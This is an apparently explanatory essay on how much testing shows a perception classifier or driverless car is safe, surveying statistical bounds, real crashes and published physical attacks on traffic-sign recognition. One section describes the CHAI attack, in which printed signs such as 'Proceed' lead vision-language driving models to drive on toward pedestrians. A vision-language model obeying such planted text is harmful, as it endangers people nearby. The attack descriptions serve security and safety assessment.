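The tester has to choose a row before starting. A tester who plans for 30,000 pictures but continues to 47,000 after seeing one error gives the classifier a second chance to pass. Under this procedure, a classifier with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

A confidence of 95% means that a classifier that misses the target would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the classifier has a 95% probability of meeting the target. A classifier that meets the target can also fail the test. One that errs once in 20,000 pictures, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 without an error.

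### Very low failure rates

A classifier that labels ten camera pictures a second would produce 3.6 wrong labels an hour at a failure rate of one in 10,000. Most of these may be harmless, but standards for critical functions allow far fewer dangerous failures than that. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how much testing it would take to demonstrate such low rates.

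Software gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input in the same state, so it may seem odd to speak of its failure probability. Butler and Finelli reply that the surroundings supply the inputs at random. If a program receives $K$ inputs an hour and fails on each with probability $p$, the chance of a failure within $t$ hours is

$$1-e^{-Kpt}.$$

One target, taken from aviation, is a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At ten inputs a second, the probability of failure on each input, $p$, must be below $2.8\times10^{-15}$. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about $10^{15}$ test inputs without an error. If $p$ were at the limit, 10,000 copies of the system running side by side would be expected to take 114 years to produce a single failure.

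Some engineers hoped to avoid this much testing by extrapolating. As programmers find and fix bugs, the failure rate falls, and a *reliability growth model* fits a curve to the decline. Butler and Finelli fitted such a curve to six programs from an earlier experiment. Even if the curve held down to the target failure rate, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause a failure.

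Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by calculating how likely a system is to keep working, given its record so far. For an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for $t_0$ hours without failure has a probability of $t_0/(t_0+t)$ of running for another $t$ hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. For a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours, the observer would already need to have seen a billion.

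They consider the target itself reasonable. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the lowest failure probability testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible. They reject the fixed limit, such as $10^{-4}$, that other writers had credited to them. Cheap computing has lowered the limit by making huge simulated tests possible, but the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. Similarly, a computer can quickly run an image classifier on a million pictures, but someone has to collect a million pictures typical of use and label them correctly.

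### How many miles for a car?

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied the error-free formula to whole cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

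This is a minimum, because even good cars will sometimes be in fatal crashes. If the human death rate is $\lambda_0$ and the car's true rate is a lower $\lambda_1$, the distance needed to show that the car is better is about

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2,$$

where 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and 0.842 gives a car that really is better an 80% chance of proving it. For a car with 20% fewer deaths, this comes to 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. For 5% fewer deaths, it is 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so an error-free run of 3.9 million miles would be enough to match the human rate of reported injuries. But a low injury rate supports a claim about deaths only if there is some reason to think that the two go together.

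When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. Waymo (2026), which grew out of that project, reports more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026. It was adding over 4 million a week, enough to pass 275 million in July. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, or about three where 50 would be expected. This is strong evidence about serious and fatal injuries combined, but not about deaths alone. Most of that evidence came from carrying the public, which fits Kalra and Paddock's argument that test driving can't supply the evidence before release.

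Waymo's cars, for example, have not driven enough miles in Atlanta to show that they have fewer serious crashes than human drivers. They drove 5.4 million miles there without a serious crash, and human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. Cars no safer than human drivers would still have had none 30% of the time. The Atlanta results for airbag deployments and for injuries of any kind are statistically significant because those events are more common.

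### A stop-sign test that is feasible

An ordinary image test can show that a classifier meets a less demanding target. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car component that detects whether there is a stop sign at a junction. The component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and the test must show this with 99.99% confidence. The test set has 100,000 pictures, all of stop signs on German public roads, because the target does not cover false alarms.

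A component exactly at the limit would miss 200 signs on average, give or take about 14. A component has to miss fewer than 149 to pass. If the test required only 95% confidence, a component could miss about 176 and still pass.

The car may also leave the design domain, for instance by crossing into France or meeting a new design of sign. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there. If 0.05% of uses fall outside the domain, the component may miss only 0.15% of signs within it. This limit can be higher if a monitor catches some misses while the car is driving. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, which shows with 99.99% confidence that it detects at least about 30% of misses. The limit then rises to 0.21%.

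The 0.05% comes partly from expert judgement, because it usually can't be derived from statistics alone. If the true figure is 0.2%, out-of-domain uses take up the entire target before any pictures are tested.

### Starting from a prior belief

Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car before testing it, which Bayesian inference can include. Bayesian inference starts from a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. When testing produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and engineers rarely have good grounds for specifying a complete one.

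Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which requires the assessor to state only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal $\epsilon$, and the lowest failure rate that any car could achieve. The method then uses the prior that fits these statements and gives the least confidence in the claim.

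If testing produces no failures and the claim is that the rate is at most $p$, the worst prior has only two possibilities. The rate is either exactly $\epsilon$ or just above $p$. To reach confidence $c$, the tester then needs about

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

failure-free trials. Zhao and colleagues set the goal at 100 times fewer deaths than human drivers cause. An assessor who is 90% sure that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. A prior confidence of about 50% gives roughly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

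The same formula works for a classifier with a target of one error in 10,000 pictures. If we are 90% confident before testing that it errs at most once in 100,000 pictures, about 8,300 error-free pictures are enough for 95% confidence that it meets the target, compared with 30,000 without a prior. If we are only 10% confident before testing, it takes 57,000.

These savings depend on whether the prior belief is justified. Under the formula, an assessor who starts out 95% sure doesn't need to test at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the belief on a simple safety subsystem that avoids machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. It is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a neural network without such a subsystem. Failure-free testing, however long, can't support a claim of a failure rate below $\epsilon$ unless the assessor has further evidence for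 the prior.

A single death can also undo most of the benefit. With the same 90% belief and a target of 4.1 deaths per billion miles, the formula requires about 190 million miles if nobody dies and 3.9 billion after one death. The increase is largely due to the lowest achievable rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. This rate has no effect on the result if nobody dies. After a death, however, a good car is that safe under the worst prior. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car being tested is a bad one.

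Another mistake is to assume that a prior that is conservative for one question will be conservative for others. Suppose the car has driven a million miles without a death, and the assessor wants its expected death rate rather than the confidence that the rate is below a limit. If the assessor reuses the worst-case prior from the confidence calculation, the answer is 1.2 deaths per billion miles, about a ninth of the rate for human drivers. The correct worst case for the expected rate is 39 per billion, more than three times the human rate.

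### Unrepresentative and repeated pictures

Every calculation so far assumes that the test images are representative of those the classifier will receive in use. Suppose 1% of the images from a car's camera show signs on rainy nights, and the classifier misses 5% of those signs. Those misses alone add up to five failures per 10,000 images. If the test team took pictures only in daylight, 30,000 pictures without an error would appear to show a failure rate below one in 10,000. A random sample of 30,000 images from actual driving would include about 300 from rainy nights, and the classifier would miss the sign in about 15 of them.

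The same applies to whole cars. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Their record is good evidence of how they will perform on such roads, but it can't be used to calculate how often they would fail on country lanes.

The pictures also have to be independent. At ten pictures a second, a camera collects 30,000 in 50 minutes, but many of them are repeated views of the same signs. If each sign appears in 30 pictures that succeed or fail together, the test contains only 1,000 independent trials, and the 95% limit is 0.3% instead of 0.01%. An error-free test has no failures to examine, so it can't show how strongly they cluster. The cautious choice is to count signs instead of pictures, or to count journeys if a dirty lens could cause failures throughout a journey.

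In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) report a belief that dependence between successive trials has a negligible effect when failures are rare or absent, though they say this needs further study. That may be true of separate encounters on the road, but it is not true of neighbouring frames that show the same faded sign.

### Wrong labels near the target rate

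If a labeller and a classifier both overlook the same faded stop sign, the test counts the classifier's answer as correct. Kläs and colleagues expect this to happen because pictures that are hard to label also tend to be hard to classify. They therefore assume that every wrong label caused a miss to be counted as correct, and add the label error rate to the measured failure rate. In the stop-sign example, if 0.1% of labels are wrong, the component must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of fewer than 149. If 0.2% are wrong, even a test with no measured misses isn't good enough.

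This is probably too pessimistic, since some wrong labels will make a correct answer look like a miss. Checking the recorded misses by hand corrects those cases, but the misses that wrong labels hide are among the more than 99,800 apparent successes, so somebody has to recheck a random sample of those too. If the target is one failure in 10,000, label errors must be considerably rarer than that.

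### New conditions and retrained models

Even a sound result becomes less reliable with time. In Kläs and colleagues' model, the probability of leaving the design domain grows as signs, buildings and vehicles change. An unaltered component that passes today may therefore miss its target in five years.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether a guarantee still applies in a new place. They use the original data to calculate a range for each probability of a perception error, and then the highest chance of an unsafe outcome within those ranges. They then use data from the new place to calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges. The result is a guarantee such as 90% confidence that the system is safe at least 99% of the time. They have tried the method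 on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car that has to climb a hill, both much simpler than driving on a road.

Retraining changes the classifier. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, because a repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record can count towards a new one. Suppose the old version has driven the 69 million failure-free miles that it needed. The new version needs no more miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version's because the assessor had 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal and has no such direct belief about the new one.

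Image classifiers have an advantage because developers can run a new version on the old test pictures in minutes. But the model must not have been trained on those pictures, and the people who adjust it must not have seen them. Suppose a team retrains a classifier 20 times, tests each version on 30,000 pictures and releases one that makes no errors. If every version fails on average once in 10,000 pictures and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above the 5% chance for a single version, which is what the team would report. Testing the final version on new pictures avoids the problem.

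### Why the bounds don't cover an attacker

All these methods estimate a failure rate under the operational profile, $\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\pi}[x\in E]$, but an attacker doesn't draw pictures from $\pi$. If the error set $E$ has a probability of one in 100,000, a tester has a 74% chance of seeing no errors in 30,000 random pictures and rightly concluding that the rate is below one in 10,000. But an attacker who finds one picture in $E$ and can show it to the camera of every passing car makes the classifier fail every time.

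More random tests would not rule out failures that an attacker could find. A network trained to tell two concentric spheres apart made no errors on 20 million random points, which puts its failure rate on such points below 1.5 in 10 million at 95% confidence. A gradient attack still found errors close to typical points. Conservative Bayesian inference has the same limitation, because its prior also describes the failure rate under the operational profile, the distribution of inputs expected in use.

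Driving records include any tampering that happened on those roads. But if someone publishes a sticker pattern that hides stop signs from a particular car, we can't use 220 million earlier miles to estimate how many people will print it.

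## Do these failures occur in deployed systems?

Perception systems have failed on public roads without being attacked, and one such failure contributed to a woman's death in 2018. Researchers have also fooled the sign recognition of several cars on sale, although most published attacks had no effect when another team tried them on four popular models. No investigator appears to have publicly confirmed that an attack on a car's perception injured anyone, but such an attack would be easy to miss.

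### What attackers are free to change

Most defences assume that an attacker can make only slight changes to a given picture. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers are limited in this way, and divided attackers into five classes by what they can submit.

| Class | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Starts from a given picture, and nobody may notice a change | No compelling one found |
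| Content-preserving perturbation | Starts from a given picture, which must still show the same thing | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | Walking past face-recognition cameras and guards in disguise |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain kind of content | Sending an advertisement past a spam filter |
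| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that attackers could fool only with an unnoticeable change, and found no compelling example. Someone streaming a pirated boxing match, for instance, can try to evade detection by cropping the video, adding a wide border or filming a television screen, because viewers want to see the fight and will tolerate these changes. A subtle change may be easier to deny and take longer to discover, but an attacker can usually try a more obvious change if the subtle one fails.

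Papers on defences usually gave the example of a stop sign with tiny alterations, and Gilmer and colleagues compared this with knocking the sign over. The alterations take expertise to compute and may not work on the classifier in a particular car. Knocking the sign over works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle, and people already do it. Gilmer and colleagues also doubt that a classifier would be better if it resisted tiny changes but missed ordinary signs more often.

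*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that compared crafted patches with plain black and white squares on a stop sign in front of a small test vehicle. At a distance of 30 centimetres, the largest crafted patches lowered the detector's confidence in the sign by 0.32 to 0.36, from a baseline of 0.78. Plain squares of the same size lowered it by 0.23 to 0.27. At 60 centimetres, the large black square lowered confidence more than any crafted patch, and at 90 centimetres the crafted patches had almost no effect. The team measured only confidence, so we can't tell whether the vehicle would have missed the sign.

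The comparison with a fallen sign overlooks some reasons an attacker might want to be subtle. A fallen sign also misleads human drivers, and any of them can report it. A change that people can't see works better for someone who wants to harm only automated cars, or to keep doing so for weeks. Such a change can still be large to a camera. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, presented in February 2026) describes an attack using infrared light, which many car cameras detect. The equipment cost less than $50, and the attack succeeded in up to 100% of tests, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter and was tested on recognition models, so the results don't establish that any particular production car would fail. They do weaken the case for ignoring invisible attacks,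 but they don't justify the older research on tiny pixel changes, because a defence against those need not stop a large change in infrared.

### Thirty attempts on four cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs had fooled a production car as it drove past. The researchers worked for Harman, a supplier of car electronics, and believed they were the first to do this to a commercial system. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee put a small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85, and the cruise control began to speed up. Mobileye, which had made the camera system, objected that a person could misread the altered sign too.

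We can't infer from single successes like these how many cars are vulnerable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first larger test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They tested four cars, all 2023 or 2024 models from leading US brands, and agreed not to reveal which car gave which result. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs, and one recognised both, so there were five functions to attack.

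The team rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they computed each attack against two public detectors and hoped it would transfer to the cars. They tested the resulting six attacks on five functions, which gave 30 combinations. They tried each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Without an attack, the cars recognised the signs every time.

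Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect, and the other two succeeded in all three runs. Both successes were attacks on the stop-sign function of the same car, which resisted the other four attacks. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks on unfamiliar models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a published rate of 18.9% was among the two that succeeded.

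Three runs are too few to say much about any one combination. At 95% confidence, an attack that succeeds three times out of three may have a true success rate as low as 37%, and one that fails three times may still work up to 63% of the time. The finding that most combinations fail is much firmer, because it rests on 84 failed runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by the brands concerned, as if all of a brand's models used the same system.

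### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang and colleagues suspect that the attacks failed partly because cars store the signs they recognise. To check this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, but these cars kept it until they had passed the sign's position.

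Suppose a car gets $m$ separate chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each of them with probability $x$. If the car stores whatever it recognises, an attacker who wants to hide a real sign has to succeed every time. An attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once:

$$P(\text{hide})=x^m,\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-x)^m.$$

With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking works 97% of the time.

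Earlier papers mostly reported the average share of video frames in which an attack worked, which doesn't reveal this difference. Wang and colleagues retested three hiding attacks, this time on the detectors they were designed for. The first hid the stop sign in 87% of frames on average, but its calculated success rate for a whole approach was 45%. The corresponding figures were 57% and 7% for the second attack, and 48% and 5% for the third. A faking attack from the same designers as the first attack had a calculated success rate of 88%.

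The formula treats the chances as independent, but the same stickers are in view throughout the approach, so successes probably come in runs. That would make hiding easier and faking harder than the formula implies.

The car's speed during a test matters too. A car covers 30 metres in about 13 seconds at 5 mph and about two seconds at 30 mph. If the car gets one chance a second to detect an object, and the attack has a 90% chance of hiding it each time, the object stays hidden for the whole approach in 25% of runs at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. Slow tests in a car park may therefore make hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road.

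Sign memory also doesn't explain which of the four cars was vulnerable. The only car that did not store signs resisted all six attacks, while the function that two of the attacks defeated did store them. A simpler explanation for why many of the attacks failed is that the manufacturers' classifiers differ from the public detectors, so patterns computed against the public detectors don't work on them.

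### Later attacks on production cars

If the account of sign memory is right, fake-sign attacks should work well on real cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on two commercial systems in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their images are meant to look like street art or advertising to people and like a traffic sign to a car. They drove past each image ten times on a sunny afternoon, moving the car away between runs to clear its memory. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign in 97% of the runs. When the team showed the fake signs to people, they answered 21% of the time that the picture contained a real sign.

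Hiding attacks have improved as well. In *Trapped by Their Own Light*, Tsuruoka, Sato and colleagues (2025) tested patches that look like part of the sign by day and change its appearance only in a car's headlights. They drove a 2024 Toyota Yaris and a 2024 Nissan e-Note towards a Japanese 30 km/h sign 20 times each, at 5 km/h. The Yaris recognised the unaltered sign in 95% of runs and the altered one in 40%. For the e-Note, recognition fell from 90% to 25%. In one case the Yaris kept displaying the old limit of 50, and in another the e-Note displayed 60.

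| Test | Production cars | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Four models from 2023 or 2024 | Hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign | 2 of 30 combinations worked, in 3 of 3 runs each |
| Tsuruoka and colleagues | Toyota Yaris and Nissan e-Note, 2024 | Make the car miss or misread a 30 km/h sign | Worked in 12 of 20 and 15 of 20 runs |
| Ma and colleagues | Two unnamed models | Fake a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign | Worked in 97% of runs |

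The Japanese test had only 20 runs per car, so its 95% intervals are wide, at about 36% to 81% for the Yaris and 51% to 91% for the e-Note. A few of the misses would have happened without the patches. Even so, the drop in recognition is far too large to be chance, and at 5 km/h the attack had to keep working for more than half a minute. Tsuruoka and colleagues attribute this persistence to the material, which reflects light back to the car throughout the approach. Wang and colleagues had no success with speed-limit signs, so their low overall rate is specific to the attacks they tried and is not a lasting property of production cars.

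Against a research model, the attack began to work on stop signs only about 20 minutes before sunset, although the speed-limit version also worked in brighter light. The team found that putting polarising filters on the headlight and the camera stopped the attack completely in three of four set-ups and reduced its success rate to 25% in the other. To use this defence, manufacturers would have to change the headlights as well as the software.

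All three teams judged success on the production cars by what the display showed, and did not test whether a car then braked or sped up. Ma and colleagues tested the car's response in a simulator, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Earlier fakes never made it stop, because the simulated car recognised them only when it was already close.

### Signs that give orders

Some experimental robots and cars now use models that process both pictures and language. Because these models can read text in the scene, an attacker can also try to make them follow an instruction printed on a sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack.

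Attacks that use simple signs often fail. DriveLM, a research model for driving, still stopped for people crossing the road when an attacker held up a sign reading "Go Onward" or "Proceed", but it drove on when the "Proceed" sign had different colours. After an automated search for effective wording and appearance, the attack succeeded in 81.8% of cases against DriveLM and in at least 87% of trials on a small real robot vehicle. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so people nearby may not understand them.

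According to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*, the robot's model recognised both the obstacle and the risk of a collision, but concluded from a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" that it was safe to continue. Because the model didn't misread anything, a test of how accurately a system labels signs and obstacles would miss the problem. The sign doesn't have to resemble a traffic sign or be hidden, so this attacker has nearly as much freedom as the thief with the stolen phone. Burbano and colleagues did not test production cars, and the results don't apply to cars whose software doesn't act on text of this kind.

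### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's automated driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the United States, used the car's records to reconstruct what happened.

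The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away. The software first labelled her a vehicle, then switched several times between that label and "other". With 2.6 seconds left it labelled her a bicycle, then "other", then a bicycle again. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it treated her as stationary or as moving along the next lane, when she was steadily crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian, because Uber's designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

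The software calculated 1.2 seconds before the impact that she was in the car's path and that the car could not steer round her. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit her at 39 mph.

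The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety management, among other factors. Classification errors were only part of the cause, but they delayed the response by several seconds. The errors involved no tampering, and a person pushing a bicycle across a road is not unusual. If the software had kept its record of the pedestrian's path when the label changed, it might have braked in time even though it could not decide what she was.

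### Glare, fog and red lights

The largest current inquiries into camera-based driving concern Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that needs constant supervision. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating four crashes in poor visibility. By July 2026 the inquiry covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, and about 3.2 million cars, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese account. In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view.

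By then the inquiry had reached an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. NHTSA had also demanded everything related to an internal Tesla document whose title roughly means "radar saves us". It thinks the document may show that Tesla, which began removing forward radar from its cars in 2021, knew about weaknesses in relying on cameras alone.

The nine crashes among 3.2 million cars share a cause that engineers can reproduce in tests. A failure rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published how many miles the system drove in glare or fog.

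A second inquiry began in October 2025 and covered 2.88 million Teslas. *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), from China's Xinhua news agency, lists 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six crashes, a car had entered a junction on a red light. Some owners complained that the system did not identify traffic lights correctly. That would be a perception failure, but a car can also run a red light because its planning software responds badly to a correctly identified light, and drivers can't tell which of the two happened.

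Other cases are just as hard to classify. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The cars may misread the signs, use an outdated map or apply the wrong rule. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to investigate, and the record lists no crashes.

Counting every crash with driver assistance on as a perception failure would overstate how often perception fails, because some of these crashes have other causes. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reported that the car had apparently been using driver assistance, and that NHTSA had opened nearly 50 special investigations into such crashes since 2016. The NTSB later found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down,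 according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

In 2024 Waymo recalled the software of 672 driverless cars after one of them, with nobody inside, drove into a telephone pole in Phoenix. According to the recall notice, the perception system could give a pole too low a "damage score", a measure of how much harm hitting an object would do. A car can hit a pole that its object detector has labeled correctly if another part of the software rates the pole as harmless.

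### Surgical ink and skin cancer

A clearer case comes from medicine, where an everyday change to the picture made an image classifier fail. In 2019 Julia Winkler and colleagues tested a commercial classifier, approved for sale in Europe, that estimates whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They compared its results on pictures of 130 lesions with and without the purple ink that surgeons use to mark skin.

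The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma when there was no ink in the pictures, and 58 when there was. When the team cropped the ink out, the classifier flagged only three. It had likely learned to associate ink with melanoma because doctors mark the lesions they are worried about, so ink often appeared next to melanomas in the training pictures.

The ink caused no missed cancers in this test, and the study doesn't record harm to any patient. In a clinic, the ink would probably lead to unnecessary surgery. A developer could easily miss the problem, because a test set from the same clinics as the training pictures would contain the same link between ink and cancer, and using that link would raise the classifier's score.

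### Has an attack hurt anyone?

People have interfered with automated cars outside research. In 2023 activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless taxis, which then stopped and blocked the road until somebody removed the cones. The method was obvious, as Gilmer and colleagues would have predicted. But there appears to be no publicly confirmed injury from a deliberate attack on a vehicle's perception.

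One reason may be that attackers have had little to gain. In most cars with sign recognition, a person is still driving and may ignore a wrong speed limit on the display. Someone who wants to cause a crash also has easier ways to do it. Neither of these has much to do with how well the classifiers resist attack, and the first will apply less as more cars drive themselves.

Investigators could also fail to recognise an attack, because they would have to suspect one and examine the sign before anybody cleaned or replaced it. The Japanese patches look like part of an ordinary sign in daylight, when an inspector is most likely to visit, and infrared light leaves no mark. If investigators recognised one attack in ten and five attacks had caused harm, there would be a 59% chance that no report mentioned any of them. With 20 attacks, the chance would be 12%.

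Outsiders often can't check whether these failures occur in deployed systems. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla removed the reasons for the stops from the public reports. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes similar redactions after a car crossed a median and killed a man. Nothing suggests an attack in any of these crashes, but outsiders could not rule one out from the public reports, or even tell whether perception had failed.

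The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence that attacks are not injuring large numbers of people today. It is very weak evidence that no attacks are happening, and even weaker evidence that a new car would withstand an attack. A manufacturer could get better evidence by saving the camera images from every crash and every unexplained stop, and checking the signs in them for tampering.

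## When does a classifier's error become a system failure?

A wrong label does harm only if the rest of the system lets it through. How often that happens depends less on the classifier's average error rate than on whether its errors come singly or in long runs. Engineers often don't analyze how classifier errors lead to harm. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025), a survey of the assumptions behind guarantees for computer-controlled machines, found that assumptions about perception support claims about safety less often than claims about feasibility or performance. One exception is an aircraft braking aid whose published analysis connects a safety target to a miss rate per image.

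### A no-entry sign on the taxiway

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from the harm and works down to the neural network. Its example is a braking aid that looks for "no entry" signs through a forward-facing camera while the aircraft taxis, and warns the crew when they approach a restricted area. The pilots still have to watch for signs themselves, so the safety assessment rates a wrong or missing alert as a minor failure, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours.

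A *fault tree* is a diagram that breaks an unwanted event down into the smaller failures that could cause it, so that engineers can give each one a share of the permitted probability. Here the alert can fail because of the hardware, the warning display, the braking controller or the sign detector. The permitted probability of a missed sign is 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes that a four-hour flight involves two signs on average and halves the figure, so the detector may miss a sign in at most 2×10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, or one in 5,000.

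At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The detector has to work from 85 metres away, which leaves it about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds. In that time it processes 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, in any order, so seven misses are enough to lose the alert. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of losing the sign is

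$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

For $p=0.1$, the probability of exactly seven misses is 4.7×10⁻⁵ and that of exactly eight is 0.3×10⁻⁵. Higher counts add almost nothing, so the total is 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. A detector that fails on one image in ten can therefore be part of a system that loses one sign in 20,000. The total reaches the full budget at $p=0.124$, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1.

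To decide how many test images are needed to check this, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured average is likely to be from the true one:

$$\eta\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

The permitted error $\epsilon$ is 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and the probability $\delta$ of a larger error is 0.001. These values require $\eta$ = 26,393 independent samples.

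### Twelve misses with one cause

Twelve images from 1.2 seconds of taxiing show nearly the same scene. If glare, damage or a sticker makes the detector miss the sign in one image, it will probably miss it in the next. Pai does not calculate what this does to the result, but the calculation needs only one more term. Suppose the detector misses a share $q$ of signs in every image and behaves as before on the others. The system meets its objective if

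$$q+(1-q)\times5.0\times10^{-5}\le2\times10^{-4},$$

which gives $q\le1.5\times10^{-4}$, or about one sign in 6,700. At that share, the average miss rate per image has risen only from 10% to 10.01%. A test on 26,393 images of different signs would contain about four of these signs among some 2,600 ordinary misses, and that total varies by about 49 from one test to another by chance alone. The measured miss rate would give no hint that the objective was about to fail.

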